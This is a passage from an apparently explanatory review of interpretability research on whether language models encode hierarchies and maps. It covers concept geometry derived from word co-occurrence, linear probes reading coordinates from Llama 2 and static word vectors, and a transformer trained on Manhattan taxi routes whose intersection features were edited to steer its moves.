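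However, the method of estimating the vectors can build this in. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* illustrates the problem with six tokens whose vectors have length 1 and lie at right angles. Three of them belong to an invented category, "blegg", and one of those three is a "lant". If a category's vector is the average of its words' vectors, "blegg" has a dot product of 1/3 with "lant" and also 1/3 with itself. The step from "blegg" to "lant" is therefore at right angles to "blegg", although neither category means anything. (The post adds the vectors instead of averaging them, and this relation then fails, but its other examples still hold.)

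The same critique reports similar geometry for categories made of random objects and for a random, untrained set of unembedding vectors. Words for joy were nearly at right angles to sadness, though one might expect them to point in the opposite direction. Simplexes are even less informative, because almost any handful of points in 2,048 dimensions forms a simplex.

To address the overlap between categories, Park and colleagues estimated each vector from a separate random 70% of the category's words, so that some of the words used for "mammal" were missing from the sample for "animal". The cosines stayed near zero with Gemma's real vectors but moved to around −0.2 with shuffled ones.

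Meaningless categories should produce this shift. If all word vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other, and the parent has $r$ times as many words as the child, the cosine is about $-0.3/\sqrt{r-0.4}$, which is −0.24 for $r = 2$ and −0.16 for $r = 4$. The real vectors don't show this shift because animal words have a large component in common, so different samples of them have nearly the same average.

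Sibling categories such as "mammal" and "bird" give clearer evidence of this common component, because they share no words that would automatically make their vectors overlap. In Gemma, the vectors of such siblings are clearly similar, but after shuffling they are nearly at right angles. The critique therefore weakens the case for the simplexes and some of the right angles, but not the finding that related categories lie close together.

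### Why broad branches separate first

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) derive the common component from word counts. They extend the theory that explains the circle of months. In that theory, word vectors come from the leading eigenvectors of $M^\star$, the table of how much more or less often than chance each pair of words appears together.

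They measured the distance between two words as the number of steps between them in WordNet's noun hierarchy. On Wikipedia, the average entry in $M^\star$ fell roughly exponentially with this distance. In their fitted curve, the entry shrinks by a factor of about 3.4 with each step. The fitted value is 1.97 for a word with itself, 0.57 for a word and its immediate category, 0.17 for two siblings, and 0.01 for first cousins, which are four steps apart.

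A four-word example shows how this affects the layout. Suppose "flower" and "tree" are the two kinds of plant, and "bird" and "fish" are the two kinds of animal. Using rounder, invented numbers, let each word have a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to its sibling and 0.1 to each cousin.

| | Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tree | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
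| Bird | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fish | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Like the table for the seasons, this one has four patterns of scores as its eigenvectors.

| Pattern | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.7 | Nothing |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 + 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.3 | Plants from animals |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Flower from tree |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Bird from fish |

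The split between plants and animals has a large eigenvalue because siblings are on the same side, so their strong similarity adds to it, and the cousins on the other side subtract little. A split between two siblings has a smaller eigenvalue because it subtracts their strong similarity. With only two dimensions, flower and tree are both at (0.65, 0.57), and bird and fish are both at (0.65, −0.57), so the model can distinguish plants from animals but not a bird from a fish. With four dimensions, bird moves to (0.65, −0.57, 0, 0.5) and fish to (0.65, −0.57, 0, −0.5).

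These vectors also have the right angles that Park and colleagues predicted. If "animal" is the average of bird and fish, it lies at (0.65, −0.57, 0, 0), and the step from "animal" to bird is (0, 0, 0, 0.5). Their dot product is zero, although we never required that moving from bird to fish leave "animal" unchanged.

In a fuller tree, the angle is only approximately 90 degrees. The word "animal" belongs to its own category and is closer to "bird" than "fish" is. If we include "animal" in the average and use the fitted curve, the cosine becomes about −0.04.

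Nava and Wyart prove that the order from broad to fine holds for trees of any depth in which every category has the same number of subcategories, as long as similarity depends only on distance and falls as distance grows. In such a tree, swapping the branches below any category leaves all distances unchanged. As a result, the eigenvectors can be chosen so that each one either gives all words at the same level the same score or contrasts the branches below a single category.

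The table for the contrasts below a broad category contains the table for a narrower category as its upper-left corner. Adding rows and columns to a symmetric table can't lower its largest eigenvalue, so the broad category's main contrast always ranks at least as high as the narrower category's. The exact result does not hold for irregular trees, which include most of WordNet. Nava and Wyart treat the irregularities as noise.

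### Testing the order on sampled trees

The researchers tested the theory on 15-word WordNet subtrees with four levels, where every word above the last level has two children. Only 21 root words had enough suitable descendants. For each, the researchers sampled up to 5,000 trees and compared the predicted eigenvectors with the eigenvectors of word vectors calculated from the Wikipedia counts and of Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors.

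Several eigenvalues are equal, like the two of 0.5 above, so any mixture of their eigenvectors is equally valid. The comparison therefore uses the space that the first $k$ eigenvectors span together:

$$g(k) = \frac{1}{k}\lVert U_k^\top V_k\rVert_F^2.$$

Here $U_k$ contains the first $k$ eigenvectors from the real vectors, and $V_k$ contains the predicted ones. The score is 1 if they span the same space and averages $k/15$ for random spaces. The "alignment area" is the sum of the score's excess over $k/15$ across all values of $k$. It averages 0 for random spaces and is 7 for a perfect match.

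Both kinds of vector scored clearly above a baseline with shuffled words, and also above a stricter baseline that kept the same 15 vectors but shuffled their positions in the tree. Replacing the exponential curve with a power law made no important difference. Nava and Wyart present the scores as curves and distributions rather than as a single measure of fit, so the evidence is stronger for the presence of the predicted order than for how much of the layout it explains.

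The fit was weaker in two cases. With smaller trees of seven words, most but not all of the 144 qualifying roots beat the stricter baseline. Activations from the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B also beat the baselines, but their fit was much weaker than that of the unembedding vectors. This matters for sparse autoencoders because the features in Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemma 2 2B came from middle layers. However, this test used single-word prompts such as "Animal", so sentences might give a different result.

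### Does the model use the hierarchy?

Nava and Wyart also repeated Park and colleagues' test of right angles on artificial vectors. They calculated these vectors from the fitted curve, which is a smooth function of WordNet distance, rather than from the raw counts. Steps from parent to child were again nearly at right angles to the parent, and randomly chosen parents again gave cosines far from zero. This shows that similarity which falls with distance in the hierarchy is enough to produce the pattern, and the Wikipedia counts show that similarity in real text falls in roughly this way.

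Approximate right angles, the main evidence for the functional account, thus no longer suggest that a model developed them to control categories separately, because a simpler cause would produce them anyway. Nava and Wyart go further and conclude that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". They haven't established the second half of that claim, because they didn't train models on altered text or remove the hierarchy from Gemma to see what it could no longer do. As with the calendar circles, a layout that first arises from word counts could become useful later.

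In one mathematical case, a model represents more of a hierarchy than closeness or word counts reveal. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, studied 101 mathematical structures, such as groups and rings, in two reasoning models from DeepSeek. The vector for each concept was the average activation on texts about it, minus the average over all concepts. The right angles that Park and colleagues found didn't appear, but these vectors came from whole texts and inner layers, whereas Park and colleagues used the unembedding vectors of single words.

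Distances between the concept vectors reflected how closely related two structures were. But word statistics from the same texts captured this at least as well, and the distances no longer reflected it once Gangloff removed the part that those statistics explained. Neither the distances nor the word statistics showed which structure includes the other. Cosine similarity can't show this by itself, because the cosine from "bird" to "animal" is the same as from "animal" to "bird".

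The models did represent this direction. A probe on their activations could detect whether an object was an instance of a structure, while the same kind of probe failed on the word statistics, which ignore word order. So a model can have a layout explained by word counts and still encode information about the hierarchy that those counts don't contain, although decoding this information doesn't prove that the model uses it.

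The landmarks around the Golden Gate Bridge are related to San Francisco as parts to a whole, as Alcatraz is part of the city, whereas a bird is a kind of animal. WordNet's hierarchy of kinds would group the bridge with other bridges, but its known neighbours in Claude 3 Sonnet are mostly things connected with the city. Nava and Wyart also tested only words that are single tokens, which excludes the bridge's full name. Their mathematics would apply to places if words co-occurred less often the more steps separated them in the hierarchy of landmark, city and country. The leading directions would then separate countries before cities and cities before landmarks, but Nava and Wyart didn't test this.

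## Llama 2's map of the world, and the same map from word vectors

To have a map, a model must do more than sort places correctly into countries and cities. It must also put Boston east of Chicago, and by roughly the right distance. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) could read latitude and longitude from the activations of Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. Their paper became the best-known evidence that language models contain a map. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran the same analysis on static word embeddings, which involve no language model, and recovered a less precise version of the map.

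### Reading coordinates from a name

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled three lists of place names and coordinates, with 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. The world list includes cities, lakes and buildings, but only those whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views in three years. They gave the model one name at a time and saved the activation at the name's last token. They also studied dates, using historical figures, artworks and news headlines.

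They then fitted a linear probe, which predicts latitude as a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and longitude as a second weighted sum. The weights $W$ minimise

$$\lVert Y - AW\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2,$$

where each row of $A$ is the activation for one place and each row of $Y$ contains its true coordinates. The second term penalises large weights, which keeps the probe from memorising accidents of the places it was fitted to. The researchers scored the probe only on places that they had left out of the fitting, using

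$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}.$$

Here $y_i$ is a place's true latitude, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction and $\bar y$ is the average latitude. The denominator is the squared error from guessing the average every time. Predictions with a larger squared error than that give a negative score. A score of 0.91 leaves 9% of the squared error, so the typical error is still √0.09, or 30%, of the error from guessing the average.

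| Model | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |

The scores rose through the first half of each model's layers and then levelled off. More flexible probes with a hidden layer did hardly any better, which suggests that the coordinates can be read along straight directions.

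The New York result is the most relevant to the landmarks of San Francisco because it covers places within a single city, including schools, churches, bridges and public housing. Even for the largest model, the probe's score is only 0.359, so its typical error is 80% of what it would be if it always pointed to the middle of the city. Gurnee and Tegmark had expected a low score because most of these places are obscure. They noted that the largest model's lead over the smaller ones was greatest for New York, and suggested that big enough models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities.

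### Held-out countries and single neurons

Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the place's name made little difference to the probe's scores, but putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered them considerably.

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised a more serious worry, that the map might be in the probe rather than the model. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country and no other information about location. A probe could weight the France direction by France's latitude, the Kenya direction by Kenya's latitude, and so on, and so put every place at the centre of its country. The probe would have learned where the countries are from the coordinates the researchers supplied.

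To test this, they left out one whole country at a time when fitting the probe, then predicted the locations of the places in it. They did the same with states for the American places and boroughs for New York. They scored each held-out place by proximity error, the share of all places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own prediction is. Random predictions would score 0.5.

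| Places (Llama 2 70B) | Error when the region is in the training data | Error when the region is held out |
|---|---|---|
| World, by country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States, by state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City, by borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |

On the world map, the probe kept nearly four fifths of its advantage over random predictions when tested on countries held out of its training. It tended to place these countries in the right direction from the centre of the map but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe has to convert into latitude and longitude. They conceded that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features cutting across countries could have the same effect. In New York, the probe lost over 70% of its advantage when boroughs were held out, so most of its predictive ability there depended on training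 with other places in the same borough.

The researchers also searched for individual neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's, and found some whose activity tracks location. Setting one of these neurons to zero in Llama 2 7B most worsened the model's predictions of climate zone codes in Wikipedia articles. Zeroing another often most worsened its predictions of the word "Europe" after phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in". These neurons therefore affect the output, but climate zone and continent are coarse properties, and the researchers didn't test whether moving a place to new coordinates would make the model write about it as if it were there.

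Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, shifted the coordinates that a probe read from another open model, GPT-Neo. When they shifted the coordinates away from the true values, the model almost completely lost its ability to name a city's country. Directions that encode only the country could also explain this result.

Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or representations that reflect the real world, and concluded that their evidence favoured the second. They called the coordinates basic ingredients of a world model, but only conjectured that the language model uses them in a more complete world model for prediction and inference.

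### Maps from newspapers

Researchers had been recovering geography from text statistics for years. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, summed up their hypothesis as "cities that are located together are debated together". They took a sample of 3 to 5 million words from each of three American newspapers and counted which words appeared in which paragraphs. They then used latent semantic analysis to compress these counts into 300 numbers per word, so two cities could come out as similar even if no paragraph mentioned both.

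The researchers calculated the cosines between the word vectors for 50 large US cities and arranged the cities on a plane so that similar ones were close together. One axis correlated with true longitude at 0.29 to 0.61, depending on the newspaper, and the other correlated with latitude at 0.32 to 0.44. For comparison, 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a blank sheet, and their average placements had correlations of about 0.81 and 0.83.

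News stories often open with the name of a city and its state, which might have produced the match. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the analysis by counting how often city names appeared within four or five words of each other in a trillion words of web text. The correlations were 0.36 for longitude and 0.32 for latitude.

These numbers are low, but the method received no coordinates, so it couldn't determine which end of an axis was north. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe was trained on thousands of true locations, which fixed the orientation and scale of its map and let it use the directions in the activations that best predicted location.

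*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) fitted probes to word2vec vectors and to five language models, including BERT and GPT-2, using 3,527 cities. The average errors were 2,500 to 5,000 km, and the language models were not much better than word2vec overall. Larger models did somewhat better than smaller ones. Gurnee and Tegmark suspected that the models had been too small, since Llama 2 70B is about 200 times the size of the largest model tested. But they didn't run word vectors on their own lists of places, so their high scores had no word-vector baseline.

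### The same probe on word vectors

Barenholtz supplied the missing baseline, using Gurnee and Tegmark's world list, the same split between training and test places, and the same kind of probe. The simplest version used GloVe, a public set of word vectors calculated from 6 billion words of Wikipedia and news text. A place's vector was the average of the vectors of the words in its name. For example, the vector for the Golden Gate Bridge would be the average of those for "golden", "gate" and "bridge", regardless of what those words mean in other contexts.

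A second version used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article. These vectors come from the words around links to the article and from the other articles it is linked with. They don't change with context either, but London in England and London in Ontario have different vectors because they have separate articles.

Not every place has an article vector, so Barenholtz used two sets of test places. Each column of the table shows the scores for one set.

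| Representation | 6,690 places with a GloVe vector (latitude / longitude) | 5,984 places that also have an article vector (latitude / longitude) |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words in the name | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.48 / 0.55 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the words in the name | – | 0.61 / 0.66 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | – | 0.79 / 0.79 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.77 / 0.81 |
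| Llama 2 7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.90 |

Averaged word vectors explain about half the variance in the coordinates. The article vectors match Pythia 2.8B and score about 0.11 below Llama. Most of Llama's improvement comes from what it computes in later layers. Averaging its input vectors for the pieces of a long name gives only 0.53 and 0.60 on the larger set, so combining those pieces doesn't fully explain its lead.

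To see where the word vectors get their geographic information, Barenholtz looked for common words whose similarity to a place name rises or falls with the place's coordinates. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising". Names of western places were closer to "ucla" and "purdue", both American universities, and names of southern places were closer to "dengue". A probe can estimate coordinates by adding up thousands of these indirect associations.

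### Getting 0.96 from the country alone

A high $R^2$ can come almost entirely from putting places in the right country. Suppose one country has three towns at latitudes 10, 12 and 14, and another has three at 50, 52 and 54. The average latitude is 32, and guessing 32 for every town gives a total squared error of 2,416.

| Predictions for the six towns | Squared error | $R^2$ | Order within countries |
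|---|---|---|---|
| 32, 32, 32, 32, 32, 32 | 2,416 | 0 | None |
| 12, 12, 12, 52, 52, 52 | 16 | 0.99 | None |
| 14, 12, 10, 54, 52, 50 | 64 | 0.97 | Reversed |

The second row puts all the towns of a country in one spot. The third turns each country upside down and still scores 0.97.

The results for real places are similar. Barenholtz predicted each test place's coordinates from its true country alone, using the average position of that country's training places, and scored 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. These scores are higher than Llama 2 7B's, although Llama was given only the place's name and not its country. Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama's predictions with the average of its predictions for the same country. This removed all of Llama's information about positions within a country, yet its scores rose from 0.88 to 0.93 and 0.94.

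A better test of a map is whether it orders places correctly within a country. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the true and predicted coordinates and correlated what was left. In the invented example, the upside-down map would score −1 on this test. Llama's correlations were 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Pythia's were 0.20 and 0.12, and GloVe's were close to zero, at 0.06 and 0.05. On the smaller set of places, the article vectors' correlations were 0.25 and 0.11.

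Median error in kilometres separates the representations more clearly than $R^2$ does. Half of Llama's predictions were within 758 km of the true location, compared with 1,192 km for Pythia, 2,448 km for the article vectors and 3,480 km for GloVe. Pythia and the article vectors have almost the same $R^2$, but Pythia's median error is about half as large. $R^2$ uses squared errors, which give a few very large errors a lot of weight, so Pythia must have more of those. Llama's map is much more accurate than the best one from static vectors, though 758 km is still farther than San Francisco is from Los Angeles.

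Every representation failed when Barenholtz held out a whole continent. Llama's scores fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and the article vectors' scores fell to −0.03 and −0.68, so guessing the average would have been better. With the Americas held out, Llama's median error in longitude was over 150 degrees. Predictions were better when Gurnee and Tegmark held out countries, probably because the neighbouring countries were still in the training data.

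This failure rules out a map in which one direction stands for latitude and another for longitude over the whole globe, but not a map of some other shape. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, place vectors are made of waves across the map, and a probe estimates longitude by adding waves to approximate a straight line. The sum has to be straight only where there are training places, so the probe could be badly wrong on a continent left out of training even if the underlying layout were orderly.

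### An axis from four places

A probe with thousands of weights and thousands of training places can learn a lot of geography by itself. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using very few labelled places. They used embedding models, which convert a piece of text into one vector. To make a latitude axis, they took two pairs of places at opposite extremes of latitude, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and added the two differences. They then scored each place by the cosine between its vector and this axis.

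With a Google embedding model, the scores for a selection of famous places had a correlation of 0.80 with latitude and 0.94 with longitude. The Golden Gate Bridge was one of the places added as extremes. Four places are too few to train a probe to locate every country, so the geographical order must already be in the vectors.

However, Feuerstein and colleagues didn't try the method on static word vectors, and Louwerse and Zwaan had already found a weaker geographical order in newspaper statistics without any labelled places. One of Feuerstein and colleagues' failures also looks like an effect of word associations. Their method placed the Statue of Liberty far from New York, and they suggest that the cause may be the common words "statue" and "liberty", or the statue's many replicas around the world.

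They also tested whether longitude wraps around the globe by ranking cities eastwards from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan. The correlation was 0.93. But the text for each city included its country, as in "Manhattan, United States", so sorting by country could explain much of this correlation.

### Word associations or a map?

Barenholtz concludes that decoding alone can't distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words. This seems right, at least for the evidence from the world list. If a probe scores 0.79 on vectors that summarize word statistics, a score of 0.77 on Pythia can't show that Pythia has more than word statistics. Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models lack internal maps, and tested no model larger than Llama 2 7B.

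The comparison somewhat favors the article vectors. Each vector is already matched to the correct place, whereas Llama gets only a name and has to identify the place. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, which is the source of the list of places. They show that fixed associations can contain this much geographic information, but not that Llama's knowledge of geography consists of such associations.

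Llama's advantage within countries is harder to dismiss. Barenholtz removed from Llama's activations everything that a linear formula could predict from a place's country. A new probe then had an $R^2$ of about zero, as expected, but it ordered places within countries better than the first probe had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The first probe had presumably captured less detail within countries because separating countries reduces the squared error most.

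Barenholtz next removed the part of the remainder that static word vectors could predict. The correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing a random part of the same size left them at 0.54 and 0.52. So word vectors account for some of Llama's ordering within countries, but most of it remains. The rest might come from richer associations that a fixed vector per word can't capture, such as which towns writers place on the same river or railway line, or from something more like coordinates. The experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

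Tracing a layout to word statistics explains how it arose, but the layout can still be a map, just as a person who learned geography from books can still have a mental map. Places near each other appear together in text because they are near each other, so a system that compresses text well may end up with a map. Karkada and colleagues' calculation shows how this can happen. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) makes a similar argument about people, suggesting that geographical maps don't strictly require spatial computation or a dedicated spatial memory.

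Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a match between structures counts as a representation only if the system's processing responds to the internal structure and its success depends on how well that structure matches the thing represented. A match alone isn't enough, because such matches are very common. The distances between states of a frog's brain could by chance match the distances between some asteroids, but nobody would say that the frog represents the asteroids.

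The second condition requires deciding what counts as success for a language model. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but most people have not yet heard. "Warsaw" would then be the wrong answer to a question about the capital, but still the most likely next word in most texts. A model trained only to predict text would succeed at its training task by predicting "Warsaw", which suggests that its internal structure may need to match only what people write. Training on human ratings of answers complicates this, since people can reward an answer for being true.

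Barenholtz's results show how this concern applies to geography. The statistics of text match the layout of the world well enough to give a recognisable map, so Llama could match the world simply by matching those statistics. High decoding scores, even alongside a static baseline, are not evidence of which match the model relies on. Finding out requires a task on which relying on the statistics and relying on the layout of the world would lead to different answers.

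### Back to San Francisco

The features near the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet are roughly sorted in much the same way as these maps. The closest places on Templeton and colleagues' list are in San Francisco, followed by places elsewhere in northern California and then tourist attractions in Europe. Directions for the city, the state and tourism would be enough to produce this order, even if the model did not represent any landmark's location.

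The layout inside the city would be much better evidence. Ghirardelli Square is closer to Alcatraz than to the bridge, and the Presidio is right beside the bridge. But guidebooks probably mention the bridge and Alcatraz together more often than their distance would suggest, because both are famous. Some landmarks would therefore have different neighbours if features were arranged by association rather than by distance, and researchers could compare both arrangements with the cosine similarities between the features.

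The vectors could contain a map even if their cosines don't follow the street plan, because location may take up only a few of the directions in which two vectors can differ. In Liétard and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2, cities in the same country had an average cosine of 0.90, and cities in different countries had 0.89. A linear probe on the same vectors still predicted location with 36% less error than probes fitted to shuffled coordinates. A full test would therefore also fit a probe to landmarks in some districts, predict the positions of landmarks in others, and repeat this with article vectors.

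The evidence for maps of single cities is weak. Llama 2 70B's score for New York fell close to chance in boroughs left out of the probe's training data. Barenholtz didn't test word vectors on the New York places, so even the score of 0.359 has no word-vector baseline.

Newer models don't clearly do better. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three recent open models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London from their coordinates. Without further training, two scored below a baseline that picked a random description from the same city, and the third scored only slightly above it. The comparison somewhat favours the baseline, because its descriptions came from Airbnb listings and the scores measure similarity to text from such listings.

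Chu and colleagues trained the models on listings from parts of each city. The models then described unseen areas better when given each location as a continuous vector than when given its coordinates as text. For locations in the training data, written coordinates worked best. A model can therefore be good at recalling what people say about particular places in a city but much worse at working out what lies between them.

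## A transformer trained on taxi routes in Manhattan

It is easier to test whether a model has learned a map of a city when it has nothing else to learn. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers only on taxi routes through Manhattan and compared them with the complete street network. The models nearly always chose legal turns, but the map implied by their routes was so distorted that the researchers judged it incoherent. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (September 2026) looked inside one of these models and found a largely accurate map that it used to choose its moves.

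They also found that the features for two intersections tend to be close if a taxi can leave both in the same directions. How near the intersections are on the map matters less.

### The map drawn from the model's routes

Manhattan's street network has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, counting each stretch between two intersections as one street. Each route is a short text with the origin, the destination, a list of moves such as "N" or "SW", and an end marker. Vafa and colleagues made one training set from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

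A high share of legal moves is weak evidence that a model has learned a map. The researchers illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move over 99% of the time, even though it keeps no record of the board.

They therefore used tests that follow the model for longer. The compression test uses two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. The distinction test uses two routes that lead to different situations, so the model should accept some continuations after one but not the other. In the detour test, they replaced about 75% of the model's moves with the legal move it rated least likely.

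| Training routes | Legal next move | Probe reads current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections, adding a false street only when the real ones couldn't account for a route. Some streets on this map ran east although they were labelled north-west, and others needed flyovers. When the researchers drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate as the model's errors, it was much closer to the real one.

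In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) later trained smaller models on the same kind of data. They changed the pairs of intersections used for testing to avoid routes that required planning further ahead than any in training, because a model could fail on those even with a good internal map.

### A feature for each intersection

Beckmann and colleagues studied the random-walk model, which has 48 layers and 1,600 dimensions. To find the feature for an intersection, they averaged the model's activations over the moments when a taxi was there, then subtracted the average over all intersections:

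$$u_v = c_v - \bar{c}.$$

Here $c_v$ is the average activation at intersection $v$, and $\bar{c}$ is the overall average. Subtracting $\bar{c}$ removes what all intersections have in common. The method needs a label for the taxi's position at every step, which the researchers could work out from the route. It doesn't use a sparse autoencoder, so the sparsity penalties and random starts that complicate the results for other models can't affect these features.

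To locate a taxi on a new ride, the researchers looked for the intersection whose average activation was closest to the current one. At layer 18, this method was correct at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

A linear readout from the features also predicted the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections, with an $R^2$ of 0.988 for both. That is far higher than Llama 2 70B's score for New York, although Llama was given only place names. An untrained network with the same architecture as the Manhattan model scored 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude, probably because rides through neighbouring intersections share many origins and moves. Training therefore added much, but not all, of the geographical information. Beckmann and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses the coordinates.

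A street map also has to show which intersections the streets connect. The researchers inserted one intersection's feature into an otherwise averaged prompt, followed it with a legal move, and checked which intersection's feature grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%. They also trained probes to predict the next intersection from activations during ordinary rides. The probes were right 89.2% of the time for intersections left out of their training, even for moves the taxi hadn't made.

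### Moving the taxi by editing its position

The most important experiment tested whether the model uses the intersection features to choose its next move. Suppose a taxi is at intersection X, one move south of its destination. Another intersection, T, is one move east of the same destination. The correct move is north from X but west from T.

The researchers gave the model the origin, the destination and a move that brought the taxi to X. At layer 11, they subtracted 1.5 times the feature for X from the activation and added 1.5 times the feature for T, without changing the text of the route. They then ran the remaining layers and looked at the most probable next move. In this example, the edit succeeds if that move is west, which suits T.

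The edit succeeded in 93% of 200 such scenes. The model never made that move without the edit, and made it in only 8% of scenes when the researchers used the features of random intersections instead. The researchers had used these same 200 scenes to choose the layer and strength of the edit, so the 93% is somewhat inflated. However, they also ran the test on all 24,877 suitable scenes, which covered 4,202 intersections. The edit worked in more than half of the scenes for 94% of those intersections.

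A model may not use information in the form that a probe can easily read. In the model trained on shortest routes, a linear probe identified 92.3% of positions, while the averaged features identified only 53.9%. But editing along the probe's directions succeeded in 20.5% of scenes, compared with 35.5% for the averaged features.

To reach a destination, the model also uses a separate two-dimensional representation of the direction to the goal, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. When they removed it, at least 99.5% of moves were still legal, but the taxi reached only 23% of distant destinations, down from 94%.

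### Neighbours have the same exits

The 4,516 intersection features overlap heavily. Of the model's 1,600 dimensions, 244 contain 90% of the features' variance, and the average cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour is 0.67. The researchers sorted the intersections into 104 groups, each with its own set of legal moves, and compared these groups with the layout of the features.

| Measure at layer 18 | Result |
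|---|---|
| Features closest to the average of their own legal-move group | 91.4% |
| Features whose nearest neighbour has the same legal moves | 61.0% |
| Adjusted mutual information between feature clusters and legal-move groups | 0.574 |
| Adjusted mutual information between feature clusters and clusters on the map | 0.192 |
| Average cosine for the same legal moves, closest fifth of pairs on the map | 0.290 |
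| Average cosine for the same legal moves, farthest fifth of pairs on the map | 0.213 |

The 91.4% figure is slightly inflated because each group's average includes the feature under test. An intersection alone in its group would always match itself. The nearest-neighbour figure of 61.0% doesn't have this problem, and it is far above chance. The most common set of legal moves accounts for only 9.6% of intersections, so a randomly chosen neighbour would match no more often than that.

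Among intersections with the same legal moves, those closer together on the map still have more similar features. But even the farthest pairs have an average cosine of 0.213, more than eight standard deviations above the zero expected for random directions in 1,600 dimensions. The features are therefore arranged mainly by what a taxi can do at an intersection, and less by location. These two influences are easy to tell apart in Manhattan because adjacent cross streets often run one way in opposite directions, so neighboring intersections along an avenue can have different exits.

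This fits Bricken and colleagues' explanation that features with similar effects on the output lie close together, since intersections with the same exits make the same moves likely. However, a legal move is also a token that can come next in the training text, so the result doesn't show whether the arrangement is useful for choosing moves or reflects the statistics of the routes.

### How the grouping limits errors

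Because of interference, moderate noise is much more likely to make the model confuse intersections with similar features. Suppose the model represents the true intersection with strength 360, and a wrong intersection's feature has a cosine similarity of 0.65 with the true one's. The wrong intersection then has a reading of 0.65 × 360 = 234 before any noise, so noise has to close a gap of 126 to make it the most active. With a cosine similarity of 0.08, the reading would be only 29 and the gap would be 331.

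Intersections that the model confuses usually have the same exits. If north is legal at both, a taxi that goes north makes a legal move despite the confusion. Beckmann and colleagues found this pattern in the errors the model recovered from. The wrong intersection had a median cosine similarity of 0.65 with the true one, and in the median case the two shared all the relevant legal moves. The model could then correct its position using the features of earlier intersections on the route, which were still available to later layers.

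In the Manhattan model, overlap makes two intersections easier to confuse, but the grouping makes the confusion less harmful. Prieto and colleagues found a different benefit in word lists, where overlap made the readings themselves more accurate.

The grouping appears early in training. Beckmann and colleagues followed this in a model with 384 dimensions, which they trained themselves on random walks.

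| Training step | Features closest to their own legal-move group | Complete set of legal moves correct | Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | Average angle to nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32.2% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 4° |
| 1,500 | 87.1% | 86.8% | 8.8% | 25° |
| 10,000 | 98.3% | 99.4% | 71.1% | 39° |
| 300,000 | 89.0% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 46° |

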